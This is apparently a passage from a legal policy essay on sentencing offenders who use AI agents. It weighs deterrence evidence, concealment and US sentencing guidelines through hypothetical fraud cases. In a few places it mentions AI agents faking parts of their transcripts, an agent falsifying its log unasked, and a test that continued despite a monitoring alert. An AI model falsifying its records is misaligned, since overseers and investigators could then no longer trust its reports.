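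Kessler and Levitt (1999), in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, applied this reasoning to Proposition 8, which California's voters passed in 1982 to lengthen sentences for selected serious crimes. They compared those crimes with crimes the law did not cover, and California with the rest of the country. Covered crimes fell by 4% in the first year and 8% within three years. After seven years they were down 20%, according to *Sentence Enhancements Reduce Crime*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper. By then, some of the fall may have come from keeping offenders locked up for longer.

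Kessler and Levitt used crime figures for odd-numbered years only. Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, added the even years and examined monthly figures from the state's nine largest cities. Crime had peaked in January 1981, well before the June 1982 vote, and did not fall faster after it. They also questioned whether the comparison groups were comparable.

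Abrams (2011), in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements*, replies that some of this criticism misunderstands the original method, which compared several trends instead of relying on California's alone. Crime could have been falling already and still have fallen further than it otherwise would have, so this is a fair answer to the point about timing, but only if the comparison groups are sound.

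Abrams's own study covers laws in many states that add years to a sentence when the offender had a gun. Because states passed these laws at different times, he could compare crime before and after each one while allowing for national trends. Gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years, while gun assaults showed no significant change. Burglaries and robberies without guns also fell. Abrams takes this as a sign that some robbers gave up crime instead of switching to another kind. It could also mean that something else was reducing crime in those states.

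Roodman reran the analysis with monthly data, a more systematic way of filling gaps in the police figures, and cities covering 80% of the population instead of 40%. Gun robberies still fell after the laws passed, but no longer clearly faster than before. Taken at face value, Abrams's result implies that making sentences 10% longer reduces crime by about 1%. *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009), one of the two studies of young people that Nagin discusses, puts the effect at no more than 1.3% for young offenders.

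If a 10% longer sentence still meant 1% less crime when scaled up to a doubling, raising the sentence from two years to four would prevent about 7% of frauds. A doubling is far outside the range these studies measured. The H/p formula assumes that doubling the sentence would fully offset a halved chance of punishment. On these figures it would offset very little, and the state would pay for twice as many prison years per person convicted.

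The best evidence that longer sentences deter crime comes from the Italian pardon of 2006, which freed about 22,000 prisoners early. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. For every 10% increase in the sentence a person faced, there were 7.4% fewer new convictions. Roodman thinks deterrence probably explains most of this, but he adds that the threat was unusually personal because each prisoner knew how many months would be added to a new sentence.

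Few users would know about a new sentencing enhancement for using AI in ways that are hard to detect. According to The Marshall Project's *Politicians still say longer prison sentences prevent gun violence but do they* (2015), the criminologist Michael Tonry has pointed out the lack of research on whether would-be criminals know anything about sentencing law. He also noted that judges who have to add years for a gun often take some off the sentence for the robbery, so the total sentence may not get longer.

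Publicity can help for a while. Roodman recounts that after Britain made it a crime in 1967 to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped noticeably, then began to climb back. The researcher who documented this suspected that drivers had at first overestimated their chances of being stopped. By 1970 the police were giving one breath test for every two million miles driven. A sentencing enhancement for using AI might likewise make users cautious for a few months, until they noticed that nobody they knew had gone to prison.

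A supporter could object that robbers and teenagers are poor stand-ins for people who run agents. Someone who sets up a fraud and works out its costs in advance is closer to Becker's calculating offender, and the difference between robbery and assault in Abrams's results fits the idea that penalties deter planned crimes more than unplanned ones. The objection is reasonable, and it can't be settled with these studies. But under the formula, sentences increase most where the chance of punishment is lowest, which is where harsher penalties seem to deter least. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, advises in a bulletin based on Nagin's work that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent when criminals see only a slim chance of being caught.

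### Penalties that encourage hiding

A heavier penalty deters some crime, but it also gives offenders more reason to hide. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that economists had largely ignored this second effect. If the sentence for securities fraud is raised, for example, people who still commit it will put more effort into covering it up. Imposing longer sentences because AI agents are hard to trace may therefore make their users even harder to trace.

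Sanchirico argues that punishing the cover-up as well as the crime gives the offender a reason to hide the cover-up. A user who faces extra years for deleting his agent's log will want to replace it with a convincing fake, and if the law also penalizes fake logs, he will want to hide the signs of forgery. To discourage every layer of concealment, the penalty would have to rise with each one, and no court could reliably tell the layers apart.

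Sanchirico would keep penalties for cover-ups but rely more on making cover-ups ineffective. Shredding documents achieves little, for example, if employees secretly keep copies to trade for a deal with prosecutors. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a log held by the provider that the user cannot alter. The user would then gain nothing by deleting his own copy, so he would have no reason to delete it or to disguise the deletion. Sanchirico warns that making hiding more laborious isn't enough, since offenders may work harder at it.

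Other economists are less pessimistic about penalties. Stanley (1995) argues that sanctions should depend partly on how much an offender concealed, provided that courts can determine this cheaply. Tabbach (2010) points out that concealment burdens the offender by taking his time and money, so it can partly replace prison at less expense to the public. This second argument is much weaker when the offender uses an agent. Keeping sixty false identities consistent might take a human swindler weeks of work, but an agent could do it with one more line in a prompt.

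### Whether agents are hard to trace

All of this assumes that agents lower the chance of punishment, and there are good reasons to think they can. Investigators who trace a false invoice to its source may find only a rented server and a stolen payment card, with nothing linking either to a person. The user may have been asleep in another country when the invoice went out, so investigators learn little from alibis and working hours. Because the agent wrote the invoice, they can't infer the user's education or first language from the wording. He also needs no accomplices who might inform on him.

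How hard the crime is to detect also depends on where the agent runs. A company that offers an agent over the internet can watch how customers use it, but if a user runs an open model, which anyone can download, on his own computer, no provider sees his instructions. Free tools such as Artex, the hacking agent in the FBI's November alert, make this easier. Someone using a commercial product can spread a scheme over many accounts so that each one looks harmless.

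On the other hand, a user of a commercial agent, unlike a swindler who writes his own letters, in effect sends his plans to a company that looks for fraud. Anthropic, for example, has caught people misusing its models and published reports on them. If the company can stop a scheme halfway and pass the evidence to the police, prosecutors can still charge an attempt. Polinsky and Shavell note that punishing attempts indirectly raises the chance of punishment.

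An agent that runs a fraud for several weeks also needs records of which firms it has billed, what it told them and who has paid. Jennings (2024) observes that the records that make illegal activity inside organisations possible also help investigators detect and punish it later. Someone cheating four firms himself might remember all this, but if he uses an agent to cheat a thousand, there will be a file, which may begin with his own instructions.

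Monitoring and records both have limits. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite a monitoring alert. METR found that some agents had faked parts of their transcripts. Police can use a saved log only if they can find the computer it is on.

The formula depends on the offender's overall risk of being caught, which also rises with the number of victims. If each complaint gave the police an independent 1% chance of finding him, a man who cheated ten firms would have about a 10% chance of being caught, and a man who cheated a thousand would almost certainly be caught. Even if an agent halved the chance per complaint, a thousand complaints would still give the police about a 99% chance of finding him. Complaints are not really independent, because if the first trail ends at a stolen card, the other 999 may end there too. But an agent that makes each fraud harder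 to solve can still make the fraudster easier to catch by increasing the number of victims.

The available figures do not establish how much that risk has changed. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints does not show how many offenders went to prison, and providers' reports omit misuse that the providers did not detect. The FBI announced no arrests when it followed its Artex alert with a broader warning on 5 December, but cross-border investigations often take years, so the lack of announced arrests is weak evidence about the long-run odds of being caught.

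The effect probably varies widely between users. A skilled criminal who runs an agent on his own hardware may well be harder to catch than before. A shopkeeper who types a fraud into a commercial agent, under his own name and credit card, is probably easier to catch than if he had used pen and paper. If logs raised his chance of prison from 0.20 to 0.25, the formula would cut his two-year sentence to 1.6 years. A legislature that wanted longer sentences for crimes committed through hard-to-trace agents, because the offenders are harder to catch, would also have to accept shorter sentences when the agents are traceable.

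### Whether the offender deserves the extra years

Suppose a county halves its fraud squad to save money, and the chance of conviction falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Under the formula, the next person convicted should get four years instead of two, although he did nothing worse than the last. He gets the extra two years because of the county's budget and the fraudsters the police did not catch. On the view that punishment should fit the wrong, he does not deserve those years, and neither does a user who happens to have chosen a tool the police cannot yet trace.

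Polinsky and Shavell allow for this objection in their own terms. If people think fairness requires sentences to match the gravity of the act, very high penalties have the drawback of seeming unfair. People may also think it unfair that some offenders are punished while luckier ones go free, which is a reason to catch more offenders. Less severe sentences would then achieve the same deterrence.

If the user picked the agent because it made him less likely to be caught, he made a choice that a court can blame him for, and his good odds of escape were not just luck. But prosecutors must prove that he chose it for that reason. An average detection rate for AI-assisted fraud is not enough, because he may have used the agent only to save himself work.

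This suggests a distinction between passive and deliberate concealment. Passive concealment is the difficulty of detection that comes with a tool's ordinary use, such as the lack of a recognisable writing style in an agent's emails. Deliberate concealment is a step the offender takes to hide the crime, or his part in it, from the police. It is a further wrong because it can leave victims without repayment, waste months of investigators' time and direct suspicion at innocent people.

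Nearly all criminals hide what they do, which makes it difficult to treat hiding as a reason for a longer sentence. Burglars wear gloves, and fraud fails if the victim recognizes it. The law does not generally require people to turn themselves in, so keeping quiet can hardly count as an extra offence. The ordinary sentence may also already partly reflect hiding. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that one reason criminal law concentrates on people who intend harm is that they are more likely to conceal it. A longer sentence therefore makes sense only when the concealment goes well beyond what the crime usually involves.

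The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a comment from a group that promotes free enterprise, supports a longer sentence for an offender whose methods made detection especially difficult, even though it opposes one for using "advanced or emerging technologies" as such. It warns that a rule based on technology alone might one day lengthen a fraudster's sentence for driving an unusually fuel-efficient car.

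The foundation's reasoning rests partly on results, since such an offender is more likely to escape justice. On the desert view, results alone do not justify a longer sentence. A clumsy attempt to destroy evidence is still deliberate, but a user is no more blameworthy because their agent happens to baffle the police.

### Counting only deliberate concealment

A useful test is whether the user would have taken the same step if he had not feared being caught. For some steps the answer is clearly no, while others have more than one plausible purpose.

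| What happened | Was the concealment deliberate? | Longer sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| He used a commercial agent in his own name, and the case took the police a year | No | No |
| He ran an open model at home because it was cheaper | No | No |
| He ran an open model at home because a provider might report him | Yes, but only mildly | Little or none |
| He opened sixty accounts in strangers' names so that no provider would see the whole scheme | Yes | Yes, unless he is also sentenced for using the identities |
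| He told the agent to replace its log with a false one | Yes | Yes |
| The agent falsified its log without being asked | Not by him, unless he knew and relied on it | No, unless he knew and relied on it |

The man who ran a model at home to avoid a provider's scrutiny is the hardest of these to judge. He did act to escape detection, but he resembles a thief who chooses a shop without cameras, and few people would think that thief much worse than one who never checked for cameras. He avoided being observed, whereas the man with sixty stolen identities created false evidence and exposed other people to suspicion. If a court counts avoidance at all, it should give it much less weight than the use of stolen identities.

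The user's purpose will often be in doubt. Many people delete old logs to save space, and many businesses do so on a schedule to protect their customers' privacy. If a log was deleted under a setting the user never changed, its absence is weak evidence that he meant to hide something. The evidence is much stronger if he turned on automatic deletion the night before the first false invoice went out. Since the longer sentence depends on his purpose, the prosecution should have to prove that purpose, and a missing log shouldn't be enough by itself.

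A court should also avoid counting the same act twice. If the clinic manager in Case B told staff not to compare bills with patients' charts, that instruction may have convinced the jury that she was wilfully blind. If it did, lengthening her sentence for concealment because of the same instruction would be double counting. The federal guideline on obstruction of justice separately covers destroying records after an investigation has begun.

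The size of the increase should depend on what the offender did to hide the crime and on the consequences of hiding it, not on the H/p formula. Someone who made detection ten times less likely by adding one line to a prompt does not deserve ten times the sentence. It also should not matter whether an agent or a person did the hiding. A bookkeeper who spends a weekend forging ledgers to incriminate a colleague has done the same kind of wrong as a user who has an agent forge them in a minute.

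This rule leaves some deterrence to other measures, and the state can try to raise the chance of punishment directly. Polinsky and Shavell describe doing this by rewarding people who report themselves. An offender with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay a $100,000 fine has an expected fine of $10,000. If he could come forward and pay $9,900 instead, he would be slightly better off, and the threat would deter him almost as much as before. Self-reporting can also limit the harm. In their example, an oil spill is easier to contain if the polluter gives early notice. Likewise, a user who confesses while his agent is still sending invoices could help the police shut it down.

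On the facts so far, the man in Case A would get no increase for concealment, even if the police needed a year to find him, because there is no sign that he did anything to avoid detection. If he had told the agent to send the invoices in the name of a real accountant, and the police had arrested her first, the judge should add time for what he did to her.

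## Applying existing aggravating factors

A US federal judge sentencing the man in Case A today would have no rule about AI to apply. She would start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which raise sentences for large losses, many victims, complicated methods, expert skill, leadership and obstruction. The rules about losses and victims fit crimes committed through an AI agent well, but several of the others don't, mostly because they concern what one person does through another person.

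### From offence levels to months

The guidelines give each crime a base offence level and add or subtract levels for particular facts. A table converts the total and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months. For someone with little or no record, level 19 means 30 to 37 months and level 21 means 37 to 46, so two levels add roughly a quarter to the sentence. Prosecutors need only prove the facts behind a disputed increase by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that those facts are more likely true than not.

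The range has been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* (2005). The judge calculates it, then decides whether the purposes of sentencing justify a higher or lower sentence. Between these steps, the guidelines used to authorise "departures" for unusual facts, but the Sentencing Commission abolished that step in 2025. If the levels miss something important about an agent, the judge can still consider it when choosing the final sentence.

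Sentencing increases normally add up, even when they overlap. The guidelines therefore rely on specific notes to prevent double counting. Where there is no note, the judge has to notice the double counting herself.

### Case A with a stated loss

Suppose the agent bills 1,000 firms for $600 each and all of them pay. No firm suffers serious hardship, the man has no earlier convictions, and a jury finds him guilty of wire fraud.

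| | Without sophisticated means | With sophisticated means |
|---|---|---|
| Base level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 |
| Loss of $600,000 | +12 | +12 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | +2 |
| Sophisticated means | 0 | +2 |
| No criminal history | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 19 | 21 |
| Range | 30–37 months | 37–46 months |

If he pleaded guilty, as most federal defendants do, he would normally get three more levels off. The ranges would then be 21 to 27 months and 27 to 33 months.

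The figure for loss comes from the table that took effect on 1 November 2026, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). A loss above $350,000 adds 12 levels, and the next step comes at $750,000. The old table would have added 14 levels for a $600,000 loss. The Commission raised the thresholds because, after a decade of inflation, a given dollar loss represents less harm and less culpability. According to the Commission's *2025 2026 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment*, 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal year 2024 would have received lower sentences under the new amounts.

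If the man had typed the invoices himself and reached only 40 firms, the loss would be $24,000, which adds four levels instead of 12. His final level would be 11, with a range of 8 to 14 months. Using the agent therefore raises the bottom of his range from 8 months to 30 without any rule about AI. A man who cheated the same 1,000 firms by hand would also face 30 to 37 months, as the comparison test requires.

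The rule on victims is cruder, because it adds two levels for ten victims and the same two for 100,000, unless some of them suffer substantial financial hardship. An agent that took $6 each from 100,000 people would produce the same sentencing range as one that took $600 each from 1,000. The two levels also apply if the offender used mass marketing, which means trying to persuade a large number of people to buy something, enter a contest or invest. Selling nonexistent tickets clearly fits that definition, but sending false invoices may not, since nobody is being persuaded to buy anything. Whether the scheme counts as mass marketing makes no difference in Case A, because the guidelines add the two levels only once even if an offense involves both numerous victims and mass marketing.

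### Losses that never happened

The guidelines use the greater of the actual loss and the intended loss, which is the harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict". Intended loss counts even if it was unlikely to occur. This matters a lot for agents because they can approach huge numbers of people at almost no cost.

Suppose the agent billed 10,000 firms and only one in ten paid. The actual loss would still be $600,000, but the intended loss would be $6 million, which adds 18 levels and raises the man's range to 57 to 71 months. Counting intended loss addresses the complaint that ordinary sentencing ignores the people an agent tried to cheat, though it may go too far. Few fraudsters who send 10,000 invoices expect them all to be paid. A defence lawyer could argue that the man hoped for perhaps a tenth of the total and didn't purposely seek the rest, and a prosecutor would reply that he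 would gladly have taken all of it.

If police stop a fraud partway through, the guidelines can reduce the offense level by three for the part that was only attempted. The defendant loses this reduction if he had already done everything he believed necessary, or was about to when he was caught. A swindler who still has letters to write might lose his nerve, but a user who has told an agent to bill 9,000 more firms has already done everything he needed to do, even if the agent has sent only one invoice.

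With an intended loss of about $5.4 million and a single victim, the swindler's range would be 33 to 41 months if he got the reduction, and the user's would be 46 to 57 months. This is one of the few places where existing rules could treat a user more harshly for having delegated. The reason for treating him more harshly is that the remaining harm will happen unless somebody intervenes, as with a bomb on a timer. But the user can change his mind too, and stop the agent. If evidence suggests that he was watching closely and might have done so, the difference between him and the swindler is small.

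### Whether using an agent is sophisticated

Under §2B1.1(b)(10)(C), a fraud that involved sophisticated means gets two more levels. The current definition is "especially complex or especially intricate offense conduct" in carrying out or concealing the crime. The guidelines' examples are a telemarketing fraud with its head office in one jurisdiction and its callers in another, and hiding money through shell companies or offshore accounts. If the offense level is still below 12 after the increase, it is raised to 12, so a small case can gain more than two levels. If the man had cheated four firms of $2,400 in total, the increase would move his sentencing range from 0–6 months to 6–12 months.

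The definition concerns the complexity of the *conduct*, so using complex software, whether an AI agent or a phone, does not by itself meet it. Sending ordinary-looking invoices to a list of businesses is not especially intricate. In *United States v. Adepoju* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned the increase for a man convicted over a forged cheque and a stolen identity, because forgery and concealment are normal parts of bank fraud. On that approach, the man in Case A should probably not get the two-level increase.

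A prosecutor could find more support in decisions of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, which has held that repetitive and coordinated conduct can be sophisticated even if no single step is complicated. An agent that sends 1,000 invoices, tracks the replies and chases late payers arguably fits that description. But the repetition also produced the loss and the number of victims, for which the man has already received 14 levels.

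The case for the increase is stronger if the agent set up six shell companies and moved the money through each in turn. But since 2015 the fraud guideline has required that the defendant "intentionally engaged in or caused" the sophisticated conduct. If the man asked for shell companies, he plainly meets that requirement. If he said only "make sure nobody can follow the money", he intended something of the kind, and a judge could reasonably apply the increase. If he never mentioned concealment and the agent chose the companies by itself, he did not intentionally cause that part of the scheme, unless he saw what it was doing and let it continue.

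This intent requirement protects users of AI agents, because an agent may choose an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. It prevents a judge from treating a user as more culpable merely because the agent's method was sophisticated. The sophisticated-means rules for tax crimes lack this wording, so a user whose agent devised an intricate tax fraud would have less protection.

### Special skill and the use of a minor

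Section 3B1.3 adds two levels if the defendant used a special skill that significantly helped him commit or conceal the crime. The skill must be one that members of the public lack and that usually requires substantial education, training or a licence. The guideline's examples include pilots, lawyers, doctors and demolition experts.

Courts have applied this increase to computer crime with some care. In *United States v. Petersen* (1996), the Ninth Circuit upheld it for a hacker with no formal training because his abilities were far beyond the ordinary. In *United States v. Lee* (2002), the same court rejected it for a video shop owner who copied the Honolulu Marathon's website and sold entries to runners in Japan. He built the copy with off-the-shelf software, and many people could have done the same.

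A user who gives an agent a few sentences of instructions resembles Lee. The agent may be able to write malicious code or pass for an accountant, but the guideline concerns what the *defendant* can do. A security engineer who spent weeks building an agent to break into banks would be more like Petersen. The existing rule therefore punishes the expert more harshly than the beginner who relies on AI.

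Section 3B1.4 adds two levels for using a person under eighteen to commit a crime or avoid detection. An agent is not a person under eighteen, though it resembles a child in some respects, as the comparison with the burglar and the six-year-old showed. The rule's purpose does not cover agents either. The burglar gets a longer sentence because drawing a child into crime harms the child, and giving an agent a criminal task causes no comparable harm.

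The rule could still apply indirectly. An agent might recruit a sixteen-year-old through an online labour platform to collect cash. Several appeals courts have held that the defendant need not know the recruit's age. But the defendant must still have used or tried to use the young person, and it would be hard to say that of a user who did not know the agent was hiring anybody.

### Whether agents count as participants

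The largest increase that could apply is for leadership. Under §3B1.1, an organiser or leader of a criminal activity gets four more levels if it involved five or more participants or was "otherwise extensive". A manager or supervisor of such an activity gets three. Someone who leads or manages a smaller activity gets two.

If agents counted as participants, a man who ran fifty of them would be the leader of a large organisation. He would gain four levels and lose the two-level reduction for having no criminal history, which leaders cannot receive. His range in Case A would rise from 30–37 months to 57–71 months.

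The wording rules out counting AI agents as participants. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026), a guide by its legal staff, defines a participant as "a person who is criminally responsible" for the offence. The person need not have been convicted or charged, but someone who helps unwittingly does not count. In *United States v. Anthony*, a lawyer wrote the key letter passing his client's false statements to investigators. An appeals court refused to count him as the fifth participant because he apparently did not know the statements were false. The case for counting an agent is weaker still, because it is neither a person nor criminally responsible.

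The phrase "otherwise extensive" is broader, but appeals courts disagree about how to apply it. Several, including the Second Circuit, follow a test from *United States v. Carrozzella* that depends mainly on the number of people involved. Unwitting helpers count if the defendant organised them with criminal intent and their services were "peculiar and necessary" to the scheme, but software would not count. Others, including the First and Ninth Circuits, consider all the circumstances, such as the scheme's complexity, its duration, the number of victims and the amount of money taken. An agent can increase all of these, so the same fraud could be extensive in the First Circuit but not in the Second.

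Even in Boston, the man in Case A would not be a leader, because he led no other people. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1994) joined other courts in requiring at least two criminally culpable people, counting the defendant. The First Circuit has also held that a manager must control criminal actors, not just criminal activities, and running fifty agents is managing an activity.

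A single human accomplice could change the result sharply. Suppose the man pays his cousin to open a bank account and tells him when to withdraw the money. The man now directs another participant, and in a court that considers all the circumstances, the scale of his agents' activity could help raise the increase from two levels to four. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's guide cites a Second Circuit warning that judges who look beyond the number of people must avoid counting the same facts twice. That warning applies here because the victims and the money have already raised the man's offense level.

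Agents that hire people raise a harder problem. In Krook's example, an agent organises an attack through online jobs. A worker who realises what the plan is and carries on is a participant, but workers who know nothing of it are not. The user need not have known about every participant, but it is less clear that he led someone he had never heard of, whom his agent recruited and instructed. A court could reason that he controlled that person through the agent, as a gang leader does through a lieutenant. That seems right if he told the agent to recruit accomplices, but much less so if he expected it to do all the work itself.

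The leadership rule is sound as it stands. It exists largely to rank offenders by relative responsibility, and a person acting alone with software has no other offender to be ranked against.

### Obstruction and overlapping increases

Section 3C1.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines adds two levels if the defendant wilfully obstructed the investigation, prosecution or sentencing of his crime. It mainly applies to conduct after an investigation has begun, but it can also cover earlier conduct that was purposefully calculated, and likely, to thwart one. A user who tells his agent to replace its log with a false one could receive the increase, but passive concealment would not qualify because it is not wilful.

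The false log might also count as sophisticated means, since that definition includes concealment. A note to the fraud guideline bars the judge from adding an obstruction increase if its only basis is the conduct behind the sophisticated-means increase. If the man also lied to investigators, she could apply both, because the lie is separate conduct.

A judge also cannot add levels for special skill if the offence level already includes the use of that skill, and she cannot combine an increase based only on special skill with a leadership increase. No comparable note covers the overlap between scale and sophistication. If a judge finds Case A sophisticated because the agent sent so many invoices, nothing in the guidelines expressly stops her from adding two levels to the 14 she has already added for loss and victims. To avoid counting the volume of invoices twice, she would have to require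 some complexity beyond it.

The same rules lead to different results in Case B. If a jury convicted the clinic manager, she might get a two-level increase under the abuse-of-trust half of §3B1.3, because she had wide discretion and her employer relied on her. The agent's choice of codes may have been extremely intricate, but if she deliberately avoided seeing what it did, it is doubtful that she *intentionally* caused that intricacy. The leadership increase would depend on whether she directed any guilty human, so an unwitting receptionist would not count.

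In Case C, only the stranger would be sentenced. He could well receive the sophisticated-means increase, since he concealed his part in the break-in by using someone else's agent to carry it out.

### The December 2025 proposal

The U.S. Sentencing Commission has considered a new definition of sophistication that would have covered AI. *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025), a notice the Commission published that December, explains that people had complained that judges were applying the sentencing increase for sophistication to commonplace technologies. The Justice Department had asked for a single, broader rule.

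The first of two options would have created a new adjustment, §3C1.5, for nearly every kind of federal crime, and deleted the five existing rules on sophistication in fraud, tax and money-laundering cases. A harassment campaign run by agents could then have qualified for the increase. The second option would have kept the five rules and given them a uniform definition.

Both options used the same definition: committing or concealing an offence with "a greater level of complexity than typical for an offense of that nature". An offender could do this, for example, "by using advanced or emerging technologies". The Commission put two possible limits in brackets as alternatives for comment. One would have covered only technology used "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users". The other would have required the offender to use it "in a more specialized, elaborate, or unusual way than an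 ordinary user would".

In most cases involving AI agents, the increase would depend on those bracketed limits. The man in Case A gave a commercial product a short instruction in plain English, as its ordinary users do. Their purposes are lawful, but the limits concern how the technology is used, so under either limit he would probably escape the increase. The man who spread his fraud over sixty accounts in strangers' names probably would not. Without a limit, a prosecutor could argue that any agent is an emerging technology and that any fraud run by one is more complex than usual.

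The definition also included a statement that sophisticated means "are often used" to increase the scale of an offence or to make it especially difficult to detect. The case for heavier penalties rests on the same two concerns. But "often" meant that neither effect was required, so a judge could have applied the increase to a small fraud that was easy to solve. It would have been better to require proof of one or the other. Even then, scale could be counted twice, because the loss table already measures it.

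The proposal contained notes against double counting. Under the first option, a judge could not have added levels for sophistication based only on conduct that had already led to an increase for special skill, abuse of trust or obstruction. No note dealt with loss or the number of victims.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposed the phrase about technology, added that if the Commission had AI in mind, the guidelines should at least name it and explain why it makes a difference. A rule that named AI would eventually become obsolete, but the foundation preferred that to an "evergreen" rule that could apply to any future invention. This is a good point, because a judge in 2035 would know that a rule about AI was written for the conditions of 2026 but would have to guess what "emerging" meant.

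The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers also responded, in a letter covering sophisticated means, drugs and economic crime. In *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026), it argues that judges routinely find the loss calculations too severe and that reform should give more weight to individual culpability and mens rea. If that is right, the case for adding a technology increase on top of the loss calculations is weaker.

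The letter's discussion of methamphetamine offers a closer parallel. Federal law punishes purer methamphetamine more severely, on the theory that a trafficker with very pure drugs is near the top of the supply chain. When Congress wrote those penalties in 1988, average purity seldom exceeded 50%. Now samples below 90% are rare. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that average purity was 95.2% for high-level suppliers and 93.3% for ordinary employees, so purity no longer shows who is in charge. Yet according to NACDL, the same 90% pure drugs can lead to a sentencing range of 51 to 63 months without a laboratory test and 97 to 121 months with one.

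The same could happen with AI agents. Using one may suggest unusual ambition while few fraudsters do so, but it will mean little once most do. The sentence increase might then depend mainly on whether investigators happened to recover the agent's records.

### What the Commission adopted

The proposal did not become law. On 16 April 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced that it had unanimously adopted a package to simplify federal sentencing. The reader-friendly edition of its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) lists seven amendments, on simplification, inflation, drugs, multiple counts, sentencing options, and miscellaneous and technical matters, and none of them changes the rules on sophisticated means.

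The omission is only weak evidence that the commissioners rejected the idea of a technology increase, because other ambitious proposals also failed. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that one would have removed half the tiers of the loss table. Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment 2026 Sentencing Amendments Explained* (2026) describes the result as incremental, with several proposals left for future consideration.

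The U.S. Sentencing Commission listed sophisticated means as a priority in August 2025, but the following year's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) lists neither sophisticated means nor AI for the cycle ending on 1 May 2027. The Commission plans a broad review of the guidelines before their fortieth anniversary and has left room for "other miscellaneous issues", so the subject could return, but for now judges must use the old definition.

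Congress can move faster. In August 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) voted to implement a directive in the SAFER SKIES Act calling for heavier penalties for certain offences involving drones. The increase takes effect on 15 March 2027 unless Congress objects.

### Two levels for using a computer

Sentencing increases for using a particular technology can become outdated. For example, Section 2G2.2(b)(6) adds two levels when an offender used a computer to possess, receive or distribute child sexual abuse material. Congress directed the Commission to create this increase in 1995, when many offenders still obtained such material on paper or videotape and relatively few people were online. Using a computer might then have distinguished offenders who could reach a much wider network.

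By 2009 the increase applied in 97.2% of sentences under that guideline, according to Commission figures cited by the Second Circuit in *United States v. Dorvee* (2010). The Commission's 2021 report on these offences gave a rate of over 95% for fiscal year 2019. Because the increase applies to nearly everyone, it cannot separate worse offenders from others, and in practice it raises the base level by two.

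In *Dorvee*, an appeals court set aside a 20-year sentence, the maximum, for distributing such material. The court objected that several increases, including the one for computers, applied in nearly all cases and together pushed ordinary first offenders towards the maximum. A typical first offender could face 168 to 210 months, more than the 151 to 188 months an adult might face for meeting a twelve-year-old online and repeatedly having sex with the child. The court told judges to apply the guideline with great care because it could easily produce unreasonable results.

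Many judges have responded by sentencing below the range. According to the same 2021 report, 59% of offenders sentenced under the guideline in fiscal year 2019 received a downward variance. The increase for computers is only partly responsible, since other increases have become outdated in the same way. But a rule that judges often have to correct for is a poor guide, and defendants serve longer when their judges don't correct for it. The increase nevertheless remained in 2025, when a Commission notice listed it among 13 provisions about using computers or the internet.

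A supporter of a sentencing increase for using AI could reply that this subject is unusual because the material itself moved online. Some other crimes, such as tax evasion by plumbers, will still be committed without agents. That is fair, so the increase might never apply in 95% of cases across all crimes. It could still come close for online fraud or hacking, where agents matter most.

In 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted another item on its list, a rule in §2H3.1 that added ten levels instead of eight when an offender used a computer to publish protected personal details about certain people, such as officials. No court had applied this rule, or the 25 other provisions deleted with it, in five years. The underlying offence was rarely prosecuted, so the reference to computers may not be why the rule went unused.

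A better model is the guidelines' two-level increase for some drug crimes when the offender distributes through mass marketing by means of an interactive computer service. The increase applies to a dealer who advertises online to thousands of strangers, but not to someone who texts a single regular customer. Because the rule requires a harmful use of the technology, not just any use, it still distinguishes between offenders now that nearly everyone is online.

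### Sentences in cases involving AI

Courts have begun to sentence people who used AI to commit crimes, but the best-known cases involve image and audio generators, which produce one item at a time under the offender's direction.

In November 2023, a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist, to 40 years in prison. He had secretly recorded minors undressing and used an AI application to turn ordinary photographs of real children into sexual abuse images. The recordings alone exposed him to a very long sentence, so the total does not show how much his use of AI added.

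England's closest counterpart is Hugh Nelson, whom a judge in Bolton sentenced to 18 years in October 2024. Nelson used software with AI features to make abuse images from photographs of real children, and he sold them to people who knew the children. He might not have managed to run this business without the software. But he had also encouraged customers to rape children, which would have justified a severe sentence however he made the images.

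A Maryland case isolates the effect of AI better, because there was little else to punish. Dazhon Darien, a high school athletic director, was accused of faking a recording in which the principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread widely and the principal received threats. In April 2025 Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school activities, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. The AI mattered because it made the voice convincing, but a gifted mimic could have done the same damage, and it is hard to see why the mimic should get a shorter sentence.

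None of these men could plausibly claim reduced intent, since a person chose each photograph or wrote each line. The cases suggest that judges can use ordinary offences and sentencing to punish harm that AI helps to cause. They are much less informative about a user who gives an agent a goal, leaves it running overnight, and finds in the morning that it has cheated a thousand firms.

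## Whether to write a special rule for crimes committed with AI

Ordinary sentencing rules can already lengthen a user's sentence for the people he cheated or the evidence he faked. A legislature may still want a rule about AI because it thinks the ordinary rules miss something or wants to warn people before they offend. Governments have tried several kinds since 2024. Some would lengthen the sentence for any crime in which the offender used AI. Others apply only to particular crimes, or only if the AI made the crime worse in a way the rule specifies. A few add no punishment but stop defendants from blaming the AI.

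### An increase for any use of AI

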